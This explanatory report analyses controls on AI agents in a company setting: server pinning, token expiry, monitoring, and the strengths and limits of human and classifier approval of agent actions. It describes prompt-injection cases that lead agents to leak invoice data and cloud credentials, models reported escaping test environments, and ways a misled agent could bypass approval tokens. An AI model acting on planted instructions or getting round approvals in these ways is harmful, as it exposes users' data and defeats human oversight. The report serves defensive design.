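Pinning a server means running one exact version until a reviewer accepts a newer one, which delays security fixes. The NSA describes a serious flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, which its developers fixed in version 0.14.1. A company that had pinned an earlier version would have kept the flaw. Someone therefore has to watch for security notices, and the NSA recommends an inventory of every agent and tool with its version and patch history. If a supplier runs the server, the company can pin only what it can see, such as the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and the supplier can still change the code behind them.

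Reviewing every change in full would soon overwhelm a small team. Twenty servers that each release an update every fortnight would need 520 reviews a year. Software could compare each update with the approved version and pass on only those that affect tools, logins, destinations or data. If one update in ten does, the team has 52 reviews a year, or one a week. This adds some risk, because an update can change what a tool does without changing any of the things the software checks.

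An expiry date on a grant addresses a different risk from one on the token that uses it. The refund tool's 90-day grant limit deals with a forgotten permission but does little against someone who steals the token, who could copy everything it reaches on the first day. A token that expires after an hour limits the thief much more, unless they have also stolen the credential the software uses to renew it. Narrow access helps in either case, because a token for capped refunds can't open the whole customer database.

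The network scans that the NSA recommends can also find servers that are outdated or lack authentication. The agency suggests comparing each scan with the last one, because servers can change the port they use. But a server that opens no network port, like those in Maryland's lowest tier, won't appear in these scans. The company needs a list of the software on its machines to find one that an employee has installed on a laptop. It can look for servers run by outsiders by checking the proxy's log for connections that aren't in the register.

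Tests of refused traffic should run on a schedule as well as after known changes, because scheduled tests can catch the effects of changes that nobody recorded. The support desk tests its connections every night, so a broken firewall rule should go unnoticed for a day at most, compared with about six months in Irregular's environments. In SC Media, Karliner recommends also checking that the company can revoke credentials and stop the agent.

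Finding a fault helps only if it leads to action. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face. An automatic response avoids some of this delay. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious call before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Similarly, `track_parcel` switches itself off if any of its nightly tests fails.

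Sometimes the test itself will be at fault, and the desk will lose the tool unnecessarily. Employees would have to look up about 76 parcels by hand that day, which takes roughly two and a half hours in total. The company can tolerate that occasionally. It should decide in advance who may switch the tool back on, and require that person to find out first why the test failed.

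## Does human approval of each action add protection?

The support desk's nightly tests can confirm that the firewall still blocks unlisted sites, but not that an employee read a £150 refund request before approving it. The refund tool's record depends on that employee because it caps the refunds the agent makes alone at £500 a day but sets no daily limit on approved refunds. If employees approve requests without reading them, twenty false refunds of £200 would cost the company £4,000.

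### What each approver can know

Daniel Reid approved the refund tool before anyone used it. He could take a day to find out what the login could access and whether the caps made sense, but he couldn't know which customers would write in or what their tickets would say. An employee who approves a single refund at run time sees the ticket, the order and the amount, and can phone the customer. The employee probably doesn't know what else the login can do, and has other customers waiting.

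An approval prompt can also leave out what happened earlier in the session. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks normal. To see the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file. Advance approval to send reports to the auditor wouldn't catch the problem either, because it would cover this file.

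### The case for asking a person

A person can sometimes judge what software can't check, such as whether a customer's story about a broken lamp makes sense. Since a refund is hard to recover, the agent should ask for approval just before it sends the money.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven on average and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Without approval prompts, all seven would have run, so the prompts gave partial protection.

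Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts appeared, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that already knows it doesn't want an action should forbid it.

### Tying a decision to an action

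Cloudflare's MCP servers were all read-only at first, and staff then asked for tools that could make changes. *WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, describes the control layer that the company built before expanding write access. The layer gives each tool an on/off setting and one of four risk tiers: read only, minimal impact, contained write or critical. An agent can read a proposed code change without restriction. If it comments on the change, WriteGuard labels the comment as the work of an agent acting for a named person and records the call in a central log. Merging a change usually starts a deployment, so Cloudflare classes the merge tool as critical and disables it, which means a person has to do the merge.

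WriteGuard therefore fixes the approval decision for each tool in advance, then links each write to a person and an agent session. To show why this link is needed, Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer, Joe, whose agent closes thousands of tickets under his name while he closes others by hand. WriteGuard would show which session was responsible, but might not have prevented the closures. Updating a ticket field is a contained write, which runs without approval, and they describe no limit on the number of such writes. The product is still in private beta.

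The security company Zscaler ties an approval to a single call. According to Zscaler's *Write Operations*, its MCP server starts with every write tool switched off, and an operator has to list the ones to enable. For deletions and a few bulk updates, the server also requires a confirmation:

1. The agent asks to delete an item, such as application segment 123.
2. Instead of deleting it, the server returns a token. It computes the token with a secret key from the tool's name, the item's ID, the action and the time.
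3. The agent shows the operator a message describing the deletion.
4. If the operator approves, the agent repeats the call with the token, and the server deletes the item.

The approval token works once and expires after 300 seconds by default. An agent can't use approval for segment 123 to delete segment 124, and an attacker can't forge a token without the key.

An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to forge a token. The server gives the agent a valid one in step 2, and nothing in these steps lets the server check that step 3 took place, so a misled agent could send the token straight back. To prevent this, the software around the agent has to force a pause between the two calls, or the server has to send the token to the operator by a route the agent can't read. The token also doesn't cover the new values in a bulk update, so the signature alone wouldn't reveal that the agent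 had changed them after approval.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve a long run of harmless requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence of carelessness with individual requests, though a plan usually gives a reader more to disagree with than a single command does.

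Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the experiment was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because the company offers an automatic alternative to human approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a real developer would. But this doesn't easily explain why they got worse as sessions went on, since they had equally little at stake throughout.

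The set-ups probably account for much of the large difference from Yan's 59.6%. Yan's participants saw 18 plain-language prompts, seven of which should have been refused. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Support staff would fall between the two, because they would read about refunds in plain English but nearly every request would be genuine.

Surveys find similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants had used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

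Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions without close review. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

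In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But the actions that Wu and colleagues' respondents most often approved without close review were those that used the internet, outside services or connected tools. Approval prompts may therefore work worst for external-network tools.

Many prompts also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some cases involved both). A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

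Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts on 80 volunteers, giving each 12 requests, half of them harmful. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instructions, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps, they approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. Arranging them around the consequence instead of chronologically accounted for about eight percentage points, which could be due to chance. With the fuller prompt, participants took 33 seconds to answer instead of 16 and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

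### Letting a model approve

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a second model that judges each action. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in this mode on every plan.

The software allows file reads and edits within the project. It sends riskier calls, such as shell commands and web requests, to a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and tool results because they may contain planted text. A quick check flags suspicious calls, and a slower one reasons about those. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

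Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | Not measured |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | Not measured | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Not measured | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Not measured | 11% |
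| Attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not measured | 7% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

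Auto mode did far better than the testers, blocking 800 commands that they approved and allowing only six that they blocked. Adding a tired reviewer after the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

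Classifiers and human approval offer little protection when the user has been fooled. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher got an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude followed in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent can reach would have stopped the attack.

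### What fewer prompts would achieve

Such limits also reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in internal use. The operating system confines the agent to its working folder and to approved network hosts, and the agent asks only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, and the benefit depends heavily on that.

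A simple calculation shows why. The call numbers below are invented, and the other figures borrow from studies of different tasks:

- Two employees approve an agent's 10,000 calls a month, or 250 each per working day.
- Of these calls, 8,000 are low-risk reads and 2,000 are writes.
- A hundred calls are harmful: 90 writes and 10 reads.
- Employees catch 5% of harmful calls when they see 250 prompts a day and 17% when they see 50, like Anthropic's testers late and early in a session.
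- If the prompt shows the consequences, they catch 76%, like Hossain and colleagues' participants.
- Each prompt takes 16 seconds, or 33 seconds with the consequences.

| | Every call needs approval | Only writes need approval | Only writes, with consequences shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Harmful calls among them** | 100 (1%) | 90 (4.5%) | 90 (4.5%) |
| **Harmful calls caught** | 5 | 15 | 68 |
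| **Harmful calls that run** | 95 | 85 | 32 |
| **Employees' time** | 44 hours | 9 hours | 18 hours |

Exempting reads from approval triples the number of harmful calls caught and saves 35 hours, but 85 harmful calls still run, including all ten harmful reads. Better approval prompts help more, though the 76% figure is probably optimistic because half the requests in that study were harmful, which would keep reviewers alert.

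If the employees' attention didn't recover and they still caught only 5% of harmful calls, they would stop four or five, no more than before. Yan's results give some reason to doubt that attention would recover. In one version of that study, a model approved eight harmless actions, leaving participants with ten prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no more than the people who saw every prompt. But 18 prompts are unlikely to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about an employee who sees 250 a day.

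### "Allow once, run many"

Many agents offer to remember an approval so that the user isn't prompted again. NVIDIA's red team calls this inadequate for actions that would cross a sandbox's boundary and wants a new approval every time. For example, a developer might read `setup.py` and approve the command that runs it. If the agent later edits the file, the same command runs code the developer never reviewed. A remembered permission to connect to a website is similarly weak because it also covers later uploads.

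*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" choices silently widen what the system trusts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Salerno and colleagues warn tool designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

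Asking every time could make approval fatigue worse. NVIDIA avoids this by requiring approval only for actions that neither the allowlists nor the company-wide bans cover, so the approach depends on those actions being rare.

The support agent also issues many small refunds under a single approval, but caps on those refunds limit the damage. Choosing "Don't ask again" for shell commands sets no such limit.

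### Drafts that somebody else carries out

A company can avoid many prompts by limiting the agent to drafts, as the support desk does for address changes. With Cloudflare's merge tool disabled, an agent can still propose and comment on a code change, which an engineer then merges through the usual process. Similarly, in Claude Code's web version, a proxy outside the sandbox lets the agent upload code only to the branch set up for the task.

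When an agent submits a draft for review instead of prompting for approval, it never holds the login that carries out the change, so a misled agent can't skip the review. The reviewer sees the finished work and can read it when there is time, while a prompt interrupts the reviewer and holds up the task. If nobody looks at the draft, the change isn't made. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the changed lines of code were also less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. That is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check better when they have something concrete to read.

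For one of its services, Zscaler's product holds changes in a pending area until someone activates them. However, its documentation suggests that a typical set-up also gives the agent the activation tool, which removes most of the benefit of holding them. An operator who wants a second check should leave activation to a person.

Drafts can pile up too. In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. A draft can also do harm before anyone approves it if outsiders can see it. In Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub's server, the agent leaked data in a proposed change that it posted on a public project.

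### Which actions deserve a prompt

An approval prompt is worth showing when the action is consequential, requests are few and the person answering can judge them from what is on the screen. If support staff can't interpret a shell command, asking them to approve it adds little protection. For the same reason, Anthropic relies on fixed boundaries in Cowork, its agent for general office work, because users may not be able to read commands.

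For the support desk, this gives the following division:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order of the customer who wrote the ticket | Run | Ordinary software restricts the look-up, and only the employee sees the result |
| Refund up to £20 | Run | The payment system caps the loss |
| Refund from £20 to £200 | Prompt | An employee can judge the customer's story |
| Change a delivery address | Draft | An employee can enter it in a minute |
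| Change an account's email address | Refuse | It can give away the account, and no cap would limit the harm |
| Open an unlisted website | Refuse | An employee has little basis for judging the address |
| Run code, if the agent ever gets that tool | Sandbox | There would be too many commands, and support staff couldn't judge them |

If the desk handles 15 of the larger refunds a week, reading a full prompt for each takes about eight minutes in total. The prompt should show the order, the courier's record of the parcel and the customer's earlier refunds. The payment system should supply these facts, since a misled agent could misstate them. It should also accept approval only from the employee's own login and cap approved refunds, perhaps at £1,000 a day, to limit the loss even if nobody reads the prompts.

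*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving. The finance team could add one false refund request a week, with the payment system set not to pay it. If employees approve most of these, the company should lower the £200 limit or have finance approve the larger refunds, since support staff may be under pressure to close tickets quickly.
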